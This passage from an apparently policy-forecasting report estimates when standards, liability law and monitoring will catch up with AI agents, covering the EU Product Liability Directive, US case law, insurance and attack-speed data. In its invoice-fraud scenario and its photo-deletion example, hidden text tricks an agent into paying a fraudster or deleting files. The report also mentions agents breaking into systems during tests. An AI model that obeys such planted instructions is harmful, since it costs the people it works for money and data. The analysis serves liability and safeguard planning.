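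NIST's control catalogue is the most likely route to a technical standard for agents. NIST usually takes six months to three years to turn a draft into a final text, so a complete draft for agents by mid-2027 would mean a final text between the end of 2027 and mid-2030. The best single estimate is mid-2028, with an 80% range from mid-2027 to the end of 2030. A date near the start of that range would require a draft within a few months and few objections to it. The range runs to the end of 2030 to allow for a slow draft followed by separate test procedures, or for ISO to finish a standard before NIST does.

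An agent standard is in wide use when most agents in firms meet it and somebody checks that they do. Most large merchants complied with PCI DSS within three years of its first version, under pressure from card networks. Britain took nearly four years to make parts of the device standard compulsory. With similar pressure, an agent standard would be in wide use by about 2032. The federal government could apply that pressure through its purchasing rules, as could insurers or the few developers whose models run most agents, but none of them has committed to doing so.

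Without it, the wait could resemble email's. Earlier technologies that reached 10% use without an effective standard had a 43% chance of having one within ten years, by the Kaplan–Meier estimate. For agents in firms, that ten-year period ends in August 2036. Their chance is probably a little higher, because so much agent traffic passes through a few companies' models and protocols. The central estimate for wide use is therefore 2036, with an 80% range from 2030 to beyond 2050.

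## Judging how far liability and enforceable law have come

Without a finished standard for agents, courts have to decide for themselves whether a firm used an agent carefully, and they already have plenty of law for this. Discussions of AI liability often mix that older law with statutes that have passed but don't apply yet, and with the few rules that a court has applied to an agent. A forecast needs a separate date for each, because a victim can use an old rule today but has to wait for a new one to take effect, and the outcome under either is hard to predict until a court has ruled on a similar case.

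Agents mostly handle messages, files and payments, so their mistakes are more likely to cost people money than to injure them. Liability law generally protects people less well against financial loss than against injury or property damage.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It counts software as a product, which the previous law left unclear. According to the recitals in the final draft, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), this includes AI systems and software used through the cloud. An agent's manufacturer is whoever develops it or sells it under their own name. If a faulty language model makes the agent defective, the victim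 can generally claim the full amount from either the agent's seller or the model's developer.

A manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract, and an attacker's involvement doesn't reduce it. Suppose a defective agent obeys hidden text in an email and deletes a family's photographs. The manufacturer owes the cost of restoring them, unless the family can restore them from a backup for free. A manufacturer may escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be difficult for prompt injection, which researchers documented in 2022.

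Firms that build their own agents may also count as manufacturers, because the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and its rules apply from the first commercial use. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian consultant's guide for small businesses, assumes that home-made tools fall outside the rules as long as nobody else uses them, which looks too generous. Using somebody else's agent doesn't make a firm a manufacturer.

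Victims still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely for the court to presume it. Manufacturers can rebut all these presumptions.

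Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that Sweden thinks the presumptions reverse the burden of proof in practice, and that the directive doesn't define "excessive" difficulty. The meaning of that term could decide many cases about agents, because many companies can't easily produce a full record of what an agent did. Manufacturers can only disclose evidence they have, so someone harmed by an agent that kept no log may depend on the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult. On its blog Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington says it expects the directive to lead to more claims.

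The new rules cover only products that first reach the EU market, or first go into commercial use there, after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left out products launched that day. Older agents stay under the old law, but Jones Day notes that a substantial modification can bring a product under the new one. Developers update agents often, so the exemption for older products may not last long. Courts will have to decide whether installing a new language model is a substantial modification.

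### Transposition and the gap for financial loss

A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states were due to have in place by 9 December. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three states as finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. That makes at least four countries ready, and probably a few more, because Reed Smith expected the Netherlands and Slovakia to finish in the autumn. Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

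The European Commission usually responds to a missed deadline with a letter of formal notice. In September it sent such letters to 18 countries over electricity rules and gave them two months to reply (The Brussels Times, *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*, 2026). Victims in a country that is late in transposing the directive normally can't sue a private company under it. They have to use existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive where possible.

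Even a country that transposed the directive perfectly would offer little to someone whose agent lost them money. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death or injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. The directive covers financial losses that result from one of these, such as wages lost after an injury, but its recitals exclude financial loss on its own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that sellers won't have to repay money their agents lose.

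The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 came closer to covering such losses. In fault-based claims, it would have made it easier for companies as well as individuals to prove that the fault had caused the harm. It left each country to decide which losses count, so it could have helped a defrauded firm in France, where courts can compensate purely financial loss, but much less in Germany, where they usually don't outside a contract.

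The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a parliamentary debate in October 2026 in which Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on amending the AI Act, replied that the Act already provides a full rulebook. That reply doesn't answer the argument about compensation, because the Act imposes duties and fines but gives victims no right to damages.

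The Green member Kim van Sparrentak also wanted liability to cover testing and development. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, lists harm before commercial release among the unsettled questions. If a model broke into another company's systems while its developer was testing it, the Product Liability Directive would probably not apply, because the model might not yet be on the market or in commercial use.

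### The AI Act's new dates

The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Six days earlier, an amendment had postponed its most demanding duties, those for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services
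- **2 August 2028** for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules

The high-risk duties for stand-alone systems have been delayed by 16 months. The delay also temporarily weakens the Product Liability Directive, because a court can't presume a defect from the breach of a duty that doesn't apply yet. An ordinary purchasing agent will probably never have to meet these duties.

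Other parts of the Act already have some force. Stanciuc reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents. Any fine would go to public funds, and the hacked companies would have to sue separately.

### Negligence and agency law in the United States

American victims rely mainly on state law, especially negligence. A firm is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and so harms somebody it had a duty to protect. Letting an agent issue unlimited refunds without checks might well count as negligence. A plaintiff can cite NIST's October guidance as evidence of what careful firms do, although a jury need not accept it.

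An AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense. Under the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, an agent must be a person, which includes an organisation, and a computer program is a tool of whoever uses it. An employer has to pay for an employee's careless mistakes at work, even if the employer took every precaution. Software can't be careless in the legal sense, so a victim has to show that the firm or the developer was, and some victims could be left with nothing. Some legal scholars would close this gap by holding firms responsible for AI agents as if the agents were employees.

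Contracts are less of a problem. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can make a binding contract even if no person looked at the terms. Federal law gives New York a similar rule. A firm whose agent orders too much timber therefore can't cancel simply because nobody read the order.

Outsiders who lose only money have the least legal protection. Most states apply some form of the economic loss rule, which generally stops people from suing in negligence over purely financial harm and leaves them to rely on contracts. The rule has exceptions, including some for false information, but a business that loses sales because a stranger's agent cancelled a delivery may have no claim.

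### State laws, federal law and the FTC

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still use other defences, such as that the harm was unforeseeable or that the plaintiff was partly to blame. The law creates no new duty of care. It mainly saves plaintiffs from having to rebut an argument that would probably have failed anyway.

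Utah has had a narrower version of AB 316 since May 2024. A company accused of breaking the state's consumer-protection law can't defend itself by blaming generative AI. California's SB 53 and a Texas law took effect at the same time as AB 316. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the Texas law bans AI systems built for certain harmful purposes. State attorneys general enforce both, but neither law lets victims sue for compensation.

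Little federal law specific to AI addresses agents or finance. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, analysed 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. The documents covered finance relatively little, although a panel of 272 experts rated it highly vulnerable to AI risks. They also rarely covered risks from interactions among several AI systems. The sample includes proposals that never became law and leaves out general statutes, such as those on fraud, so it is better evidence of what officials were writing about than of what victims can use in court.

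Congress has apparently not passed a general law on AI liability. Law360's *Product Liability's Regulatory & Legislative Recap So Far* notes that lawmakers proposed AI safeguards during the summer and early autumn of 2026. Congress has not agreed to override state AI laws either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking for a federal framework to replace conflicting state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so AB 316 still applies. A future federal statute could override AB 316 and, depending on its wording, might also limit ordinary negligence claims.

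The Federal Trade Commission has used its existing powers, as it did against spammers. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency had confirmed a consumer-protection investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). These demands are compulsory, unlike the access that the two companies gave their outside assessors. But they only collect evidence, so they don't count as enforcement on the record sheet.

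### Britain's plan to agree principles first

Britain intends to seek international principles before it legislates. In a speech published as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks. Britain will pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Burnham indicated a dedicated AI bill should come afterwards. In September, a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill.

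If the government keeps to that order, a British statute on liability for agents is unlikely to take effect before 2028. Until then, victims can rely on contract law, negligence and the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Act imposes liability without fault for defective goods, but it is doubtful whether it covers software sold on its own. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began a review of product liability in 2025.

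### What courts have decided

In the best-known ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had negligently given false information through its chatbot. The chatbot had said that customers could claim the bereavement discount after travelling, and Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother's death. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

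The result is sensible but settles little. The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts, even in Canada. The chatbot only provided information, so the tribunal didn't have to consider what happens when software takes an action nobody intended. Moffatt recovered a purely financial loss because the law on false statements is one of the exceptions to the usual rule against recovering such losses.

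The regional court in Kiel, Germany, reached a similar conclusion that month. A business information service had published a false notice that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The court held the service responsible even though its software had made the mistake automatically.

American courts have begun to extend responsibility to AI suppliers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a discrimination claim to proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, because employers had arguably delegated part of their hiring to the company. In May 2025 a Florida judge let a family bring product-liability claims over the design of a chatbot made by Character.AI. Neither decision established who was liable, and Character.AI later agreed to settle.

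The leading case on unauthorised access is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's Comet browser contains an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and complained that the agent identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, as six products in the AI Agent Index did. In March 2026 a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She thought Amazon would probably win under the federal computer-fraud law, because a customer's permission to enter an account isn't the same as Amazon's permission. An appeals court suspended the injunction later that month.

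Perplexity knew that Amazon objected. Accidental break-ins during tests are harder cases because the computer-fraud law applies to intentional access, and the developer may not have intended its agent to enter a real company's systems. The victim could claim negligence instead, but the economic loss rule could bar that claim if its only loss was the cost of investigating.

### Insurers' exclusions and new policies

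Businesses can be less sure than before that their insurers will pay for harm caused by AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced exclusions for harm from generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies, which cover injuries and property damage. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. Jones Day reports that insurers in Europe are already allowing for the Product Liability Directive in their premiums and tightening their conditions.

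Other insurers see agents as a new market. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI that performs worse than expected. AIUC combines insurance with its certificate for agents. These policies could be more useful than the exclusions suggest, because an insurer that has to pay for failures has a reason to insist on logs and spending limits. But no government seems to require firms to insure their agents the way car owners must insure their cars.

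### An example: a purchasing agent pays a fraudster

Suppose a furniture maker with 60 employees uses an agent to pay its timber suppliers. A fraudster sends an invoice that appears to come from a regular supplier but has a new account number. In hidden text, the fraudster tells the agent that a manager has approved the change. The agent pays 80,000 dollars or euros, the fraudster disappears, and the real supplier still wants its money. The agent's developer charges 12,000 a year and limits its liability to one year's fees.

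| Who might pay | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The real supplier | Only if its own carelessness helped the fraudster, for example through a hacked mailbox | Depends on national contract law |
| The firm's bank | Probably not, because the firm had authorised the agent to make payments | Probably not, unless the bank failed to check the payee's name against the account |
| The agent's developer | At most $12,000, and only if it broke the contract | At most €12,000, unless national law invalidates the limit |
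| Makers of defective products | Nothing, because the loss is purely financial | Nothing, because the victim is a company and lost only money |
| The firm's insurer | Depends on the policy's wording | Depends on the policy's wording |

The firm loses between 68,000 and 80,000 in either place, before any insurance, partly because it deliberately gave its agent the authority to pay invoices. Banks usually have to refund payments that a customer didn't authorise, but the agent still had that authority when it was tricked, as an employee would have if they had fallen for the same invoice.

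AB 316 would change little, because it would stop the developer from blaming the agent's autonomy but wouldn't remove the limit in the contract. Insurance could also fail to cover the loss, because policies against payment fraud often cover the deception of an employee, and no employee was deceived here.

The European name check offers the best chance of avoiding the loss. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the payee's name matches the account before a transfer in euros and warn of any mismatch. If the bank skips the check, it may owe a refund. If it sends a warning and the agent continues anyway, the firm bears the loss. Companies can opt out of the check for payments they send in batches.

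Individuals have stronger rights against their banks, but using an agent may weaken them. ActuIA reports that on 13 October JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses. US rules partly support the bank, because they don't protect a consumer who gives another person access to an account and doesn't revoke it. Whether software counts as another person is untested. In Britain, banks must generally reimburse individuals and very small businesses for up to £85,000 when a fraudster tricks them into making a bank transfer. The furniture maker has too many employees to qualify.

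### The stage each jurisdiction has reached

| Jurisdiction | Old law that already applies | New rules | Tested in court on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | National contract and fault law | Product Liability Directive, from 9 December 2026 where national law is ready | Apparently not |
| United States | Negligence, contract and consumer-protection law | AB 316 and other state laws in force, no general federal law | Preliminary rulings only |
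| Britain | Negligence, contract and the 1987 Act | None, international principles come first | Apparently not |

Only some US states have reached the fifth event on the record sheet, a binding rule. The EU reaches it on 9 December in the countries that are ready, and Britain has not reached it. None of the three has imposed a penalty or issued a final judgment under a rule written for AI that settles who pays for an agent's mistake. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the practical effect of Germany's law to become clear only with the first rulings. A first judgment about an agent is unlikely before 2028, because someone has to be harmed by a newly released product and then take the case to trial.

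Liability for agents therefore needs more than one entry. For injuries and property damage the lag is zero, as it was for driverless cars, because negligence law already applied before agents spread. The lag is also zero for a firm's own bad payments, because the firm bears the loss, as Knight Capital did. For outsiders who lose only money, the lag is censored (still running) in all three jurisdictions, and no law due to take effect by the end of 2028 would end it.

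## Testing whether faster adoption changes the lag

If agents spread faster than earlier technologies did, the base rates may be misleading. Fast adoption could change both how many years pass before effective oversight arrives and how much agents are used in those years. The two effects need separate tests because a five-year lag exposes many more people to harm if nearly all firms use agents by the end of it than if half do.

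### Reasons to expect a shorter lag

If major incidents happen in proportion to use, a technology that spreads quickly has its first one sooner, and legislators hear about it sooner. The break-ins by AI models came to light about nine months after coding agents reached mass deployment, and probably at about the time agents in firms reached it. The Cambridge Analytica scandal came almost twelve years after social media reached mass deployment.

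Governments also started work on AI rules early. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, four years before coding agents became common products. Italy's data protection authority used existing privacy law to block ChatGPT about four months after its launch, and China had binding rules on generative AI in force within nine months of the launch. In January 2026 Singapore published a voluntary framework written specifically for agents.

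A hand-coded count of AI regulatory events between 2015 and 2025 shows the same surge. The rate rose nearly sevenfold, from 0.15 events a month before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to 1.00 a month afterwards. But if the count covers all eleven years, these rates imply only about 14 events before the launch and 37 after it.

The count includes regulatory events of every kind, so it doesn't show how many created an enforced duty. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT's popularity caused the increase. Statistical tests on the data could not determine whether public attention led to regulation or whether attention, press coverage and AI capabilities were rising together. Some of the later events, including the final AI Act, came from work that began before ChatGPT existed.

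The number of regulatory events can rise while the lag grows. The EU passed a new law to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties by 16 months, and a simple count would probably have recorded that as more regulation. Few of the American documents discuss agents in any depth. Of the 684 federal documents that Hung and colleagues analysed, nine mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and only one discusses them in detail.

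### Reasons to expect no change

Consultation, drafting and litigation take about as long for a popular technology as for an obscure one. ISO members get twelve weeks to vote on a draft standard, no matter how many firms use the product. OSHA's rules took almost eight years on average, and many dealt with hazards that had been widespread for decades.

Even uncontroversial measures can be slow to pass. Hung and colleagues found that several AI provisions took more than a year to get from proposal to enactment. Opposition from AI companies is very unlikely to explain the longest wait they cite, 664 days, which was for a research fellowship in flood forecasting that listed machine learning as a possible topic.

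*Law Proofing the Future* gives a further reason, which legal scholars call ossification. Rulemaking in US agencies has accumulated so many procedures and legal risks that agencies often avoid it and rely instead on guidance documents and informal enforcement. A surge of public attention doesn't remove those procedures, and may only produce voluntary guidance sooner.

Fast adoption might even lengthen the lag. A technology that changes quickly can make a draft law outdated before anyone votes on it. ChatGPT appeared while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, and the negotiators had to write a new chapter for general-purpose models.

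Faster adoption also lengthens the lag even if the rules arrive on the same date, because the lag is counted from when adoption reaches 10%. If a tenth of Americans had flown by 1920, the federal aviation rules of 1926 would have counted as six years late instead of early.

The case that faster adoption does not change the lag is strongest for new statutes and technical standards. It is weaker for simple orders under existing powers, since the SEC approved its circuit breaker only 35 days after the flash crash.

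### Adoption speed and lag in the past cases

Six of the ten technologies have both a measured lag and enough data to estimate a rough growth rate, r, from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. The rate for cars assumes that about 60% of American households owned one by 1930. The rate for email is the rate for the internet as a whole. Of the other four technologies, connected devices have no usable adoption series, drones and driverless cars have not clearly passed 10% adoption, and aircraft had federal rules long before they passed 10%.

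| Technology | r per year | Monitoring lag | Standards lag | Liability lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 0.16 | 0 | 5 | 17+ |
| Cars | 0.17 | 3 | 58 | 19 |
| Email | 0.36 | No entry | 29 | 31+ |
| Automated trading | 0.45 | 21 | 10 | 0 |
| Social media | 0.50 | 19 | 20+ | 20+ |
| Web commerce | 0.51 | 7 | 8 | 27+ |

The monitoring lag tended to be longer for technologies that spread faster. The rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists and runs from −1 to 1, is 0.6. With only five cases, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in three. Only a perfect match between the two orders would pass the usual 5% test.

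For standards, the correlation is close to zero, between −0.1 and 0.2 depending on when social media eventually gets a standard. The three technologies adopted most slowly waited longer overall (5, 29 and 58 years) than the three adopted fastest (8, 10 and more than 20 years). Cars account for most of that difference, so it is weak evidence that faster adoption shortens the lag. Liability shows no clear pattern.

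These results don't prove that adoption speed has no effect. With only six cases, we could easily miss a large effect in either direction, and other factors vary with speed. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* shows that newer technologies have generally spread faster than older ones, and more existing law can also be applied to newer technologies. Causation may also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a view that worries about liability and regulatory approval slow adoption. If that is right, the lack of a rule can slow adoption, even though faster adoption was expected to bring the rule sooner.

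The more serious problem is that nothing in the table spread as fast as coding agents have. The highest r is 0.51, whereas coding agents on GitHub had an r of about 3.6 in their first year, if they started from 1% of projects. The cases therefore provide little evidence about the lag at that speed.

They do allow a narrower test of the argument about early incidents. An early incident can lead institutions to start responding sooner, but it can't shorten the response itself. Starting each lag at mass deployment or the first major incident, whichever came later, would measure only the response.

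For technologies that passed 10% use without effective monitoring, this changes the lags from 3, 6, 7, 12+, 19 and 21 years to 3, 6, 7, 10+, 8 and 14 years. Their Kaplan–Meier median falls from 13 years to 7.5, while the median for standards stays at 29.

The 7.5-year figure is probably too low, because counting from Cambridge Analytica makes the response to social media look quicker than counting from an earlier scandal would. Using the original 19 years for social media raises the monitoring median to 10.5 years.

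### Exposure before oversight

The years of lag leave out how many people or firms use the technology in the meantime. Exposure before oversight is the area under the adoption curve between mass deployment and effective oversight:

E = ∫ A(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = L

A(t) is the share of the population using the technology t years after mass deployment, and L is the lag. The unit is the adoption-year, which is the whole population using the technology for one year, or half of it for two years.

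For a logistic curve that starts at 10% and has a ceiling of 100%, the formulas are:

- A(t) = 1 / (1 + 9·exp(−rt))
- E = (1/r) · ln((exp(rL) + 9) / 10)

Suppose the lag is five years and r is 0.5, close to the rate at which US firms are adopting AI of any kind. Then exp(2.5) is 12.2, adoption reaches 12.2/21.2, or 58%, by the time oversight arrives, and exposure is 2 × ln(2.12), or 1.5 adoption-years. With an r of 1.5, adoption passes 99% and exposure is about 3.5 adoption-years. Institutions take five years in both cases, but more than twice as much use happens without effective oversight when r is 1.5.

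Keeping exposure at 1.5 adoption-years with the faster curve would mean cutting the lag from five years to about three. The same calculation for longer lags gives:

| Lag | Exposure at r = 0.5 | Exposure at r = 1.5 | Lag at r = 1.5 that keeps exposure at the r = 0.5 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 years |
| 10 years | 5.5 | 8.5 | 7.0 years |
| 29 years | 24.4 | 27.5 | 25.9 years |

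Going from the slower adoption rate to the faster one adds at most about 3.1 adoption-years of exposure. Once nearly everyone uses the technology, each further year of lag adds one adoption-year on either curve. Adoption speed therefore makes the largest proportional difference when the lag is short. If oversight takes decades, exposure depends almost entirely on the length of the lag.

A lower ceiling on adoption also narrows the gap in adoption-years between the two rates. If only half of firms ever use agents, a five-year lag gives 1.2 adoption-years at the slower rate and 2.0 at the faster one. The lag at the faster rate would have to be 3.4 years for the two to be equal.

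*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) applies similar reasoning to jobs. In its economic model, slow diffusion leaves institutions time to absorb the displacement of workers, while fast diffusion makes a contraction more likely. This result follows from the model's assumptions and isn't evidence about how fast AI will spread.

Exposure measures use rather than harm, so a firm whose agent drafts one email a month adds as much to it as a firm whose agent pays every supplier. A better measure would weight each firm by what its agents are allowed to do, but no adoption survey collects that information.

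### How quickly organisations will adopt agents

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations adopt AI slowly, however capable the models are. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they divide the process into four stages: developers improve a model's capabilities, somebody turns the model into a product, users learn to work with it, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits. A better model doesn't remove the limits on the last stages, because they lie outside the technology. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on equipment designed in the middle of the last century.

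Narayanan and Kapoor think that most statistics on "rapid adoption" confuse availability with use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users ran one on a given day. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, reports that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

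The figure for reasoning models is now out of date, as Narayanan and Kapoor partly acknowledge. Use of these models rose sharply after GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Evidently, developers can remove some barriers to adoption by changing a default setting.

Anthropic (2025), which sells AI, called the speed of AI adoption unprecedented. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, call it fast but not without precedent. They count from the 2019 release of the language model GPT-2, not from ChatGPT. From that start, use of AI of all kinds at work took seven years to reach 45% of employed adults in 2026, about as long as the internet took. Few office workers could have done much with GPT-2, so this start date probably makes adoption look slower than it was.

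Comparing growth rates avoids the argument about start dates. In the data that Esposito and Zhang cite, use at work rose from 33% of employed adults in mid-2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026. Assuming a ceiling of 100%, the growth rate r is about 0.27, lower than the internet's 0.36. At that rate, a five-year lag starting at 10% adoption would end with 30% of the population using the technology and exposure of only 0.9 adoption-years.

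Agents, however, have spread quickly so far. Codex's weekly users grew fivefold in five months of 2026, and more than a fifth of GitHub projects had used a coding agent within a year of the first rapid growth. One reason may be that many firms already had accounts, data and staff in place from using chatbots. Adoption also varies a great deal by industry. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that it was very aggressive among large technology companies and slow but accelerating among the rest.

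None of this shows that organisations have adapted. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which draws on data from ChatGPT's business customers, concludes that adoption is only the beginning of deployment, because firms still have to find good uses and reorganise work around them. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor on productivity but is less reassuring about risk, because an invoice agent can pay the wrong account in its first week, long before the firm has reorganised its finance department.

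Most uses of AI are mundane, even in risky professions. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose by one percentage point in a year, to about 12% in 2024. If firms are equally slow to let agents make payments or change records, exposure to serious harm will grow more slowly than the number of users. But a growing share of agent tools can take actions, which suggests exposure may not lag behind in this way, although most of that evidence comes from software development.

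The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) leaves open whether AI adoption will speed up. Some experts expect it to once firms see real gains in productivity, while others think organisations and regulators need years to adapt, however capable the technology is. Programmers adopted coding assistants widely within one to four years of release, but medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training.

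Bengio and colleagues point out that policies designed for rapid deployment may come too early, while policies that assume slow adoption may be too weak. Their report dates from February 2026, before most of that year's growth in agents. Evidence since then favours fast adoption much more clearly in software than elsewhere.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also raises the more radical possibility that very capable systems could speed up their own integration into firms. An agent that connects itself to a company's accounting software would remove one of the slower steps. AI already helps write most new MCP servers, so this has begun on a small scale. But the agent can't sign the contract or decide who in the company answers for its mistakes, so we should consider high values of r without assuming them.

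### How far to adjust the base rate

The median for monitoring should fall from 13 years to about ten. The whole reduction comes from the early incident, because the past cases give no other reason to think fast adoption shortens the lag. Ten years is close to the 10.5 that results from leaving social media's lag unchanged, with only a little weight on the more optimistic 7.5.

The base rates for standards and liability should stay where they are, because early incidents did not change the median for standards and half of the liability cases are still unfinished. The surge in regulatory events is a reason to expect more first drafts and guidance, but the postponed duties in Europe show that these can come long before a rule takes effect.

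Faster adoption requires a larger adjustment to exposure than to the lag. With a ten-year monitoring lag and an adoption ceiling of 100%, exposure would be 5.5 adoption-years if agents spread at the slower rate and 8.5 at the faster one. To keep exposure at 5.5 on the faster curve, effective monitoring would have to arrive after seven years instead of ten.

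## Testing whether machine-speed action changes the lag

Agents also act faster than the people who supervise them, so the historical lags could be misleading even if agents spread no faster than the internet did. Machine-speed action is anything an automated system completes before a person could notice and intervene. Its effect on the lag depends on how long an agent takes to do harm, how long its operator takes to notice and stop it, and how long institutions take to make rules. Agents have made some kinds of harm faster and much cheaper. They have had little visible effect on how long rules take to make, and their speed doesn't explain the slowest detections of 2026.

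A rough formula connects the clocks:

harmful actions before oversight = incidents per year × years of lag × harmful actions per hour × hours before somebody stops the agent

Suppose invoice agents across an industry go wrong ten times a year, and each time send 20 bad payments an hour for eight hours before anyone stops them. Over a ten-year lag, they would send 16,000 bad payments. Agents that worked ten times faster would send 160,000. For the original agents, halving the lag would cut the total to 8,000, but an automatic check that stopped each agent after six minutes would cut it to 200 without changing the lag.

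### How quickly attackers do harm

Security firms have timed intruders for years, so their figures give a baseline. CrowdStrike (2026) measures how fast criminals spread inside a network. Mandiant (2026), Google's incident-response business, uses its own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025, which Kutscher (2026) summarises in *M-Trends 2026*.

| Measure | 2025 | Earlier | Cases covered |
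|---|---|---|---|
| From first access to movement onto another system | Average 29 minutes, fastest 27 seconds | About 48 minutes in 2024 | Criminal break-ins seen by CrowdStrike |
| From first access to handing the network over to another group | Median 22 seconds | More than 8 hours in 2022 | Mandiant investigations that involved a hand-off |
| From release of a fix to first exploitation of the flaw | Mean of about −7 days | Longer | Flaws that attackers exploited |
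| From break-in to detection | Median 14 days | 11 days in 2024 | All Mandiant investigations |

The minus sign means that, on average, attackers were using a flaw a week before the software's maker released a fix. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could lower that average a lot, so it may not describe a typical flaw.

The 22-second hand-off time comes mostly from a change in how criminals divide the work, rather than from machine speed. The group that breaks in now often installs the next group's software straight away, so there is nothing left to negotiate. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that hand-offs appeared in only 9% of the 2025 investigations. Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Attackers were evidently getting faster before they had capable agents, so we can't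 tell from these figures how much agents have added to their speed.

The evidence from autumn 2026 is more direct. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using agent software built for security testing, which works quickly, searches exhaustively and costs little to run. On 5 December, the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. It didn't identify the attackers or say which US agencies they had targeted (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

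The most striking count comes from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The daily rate rose from fewer than seven to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has published a count of those that did. One break-in at a shared supplier can also produce a cluster of reports by obliging many of its customers to file.

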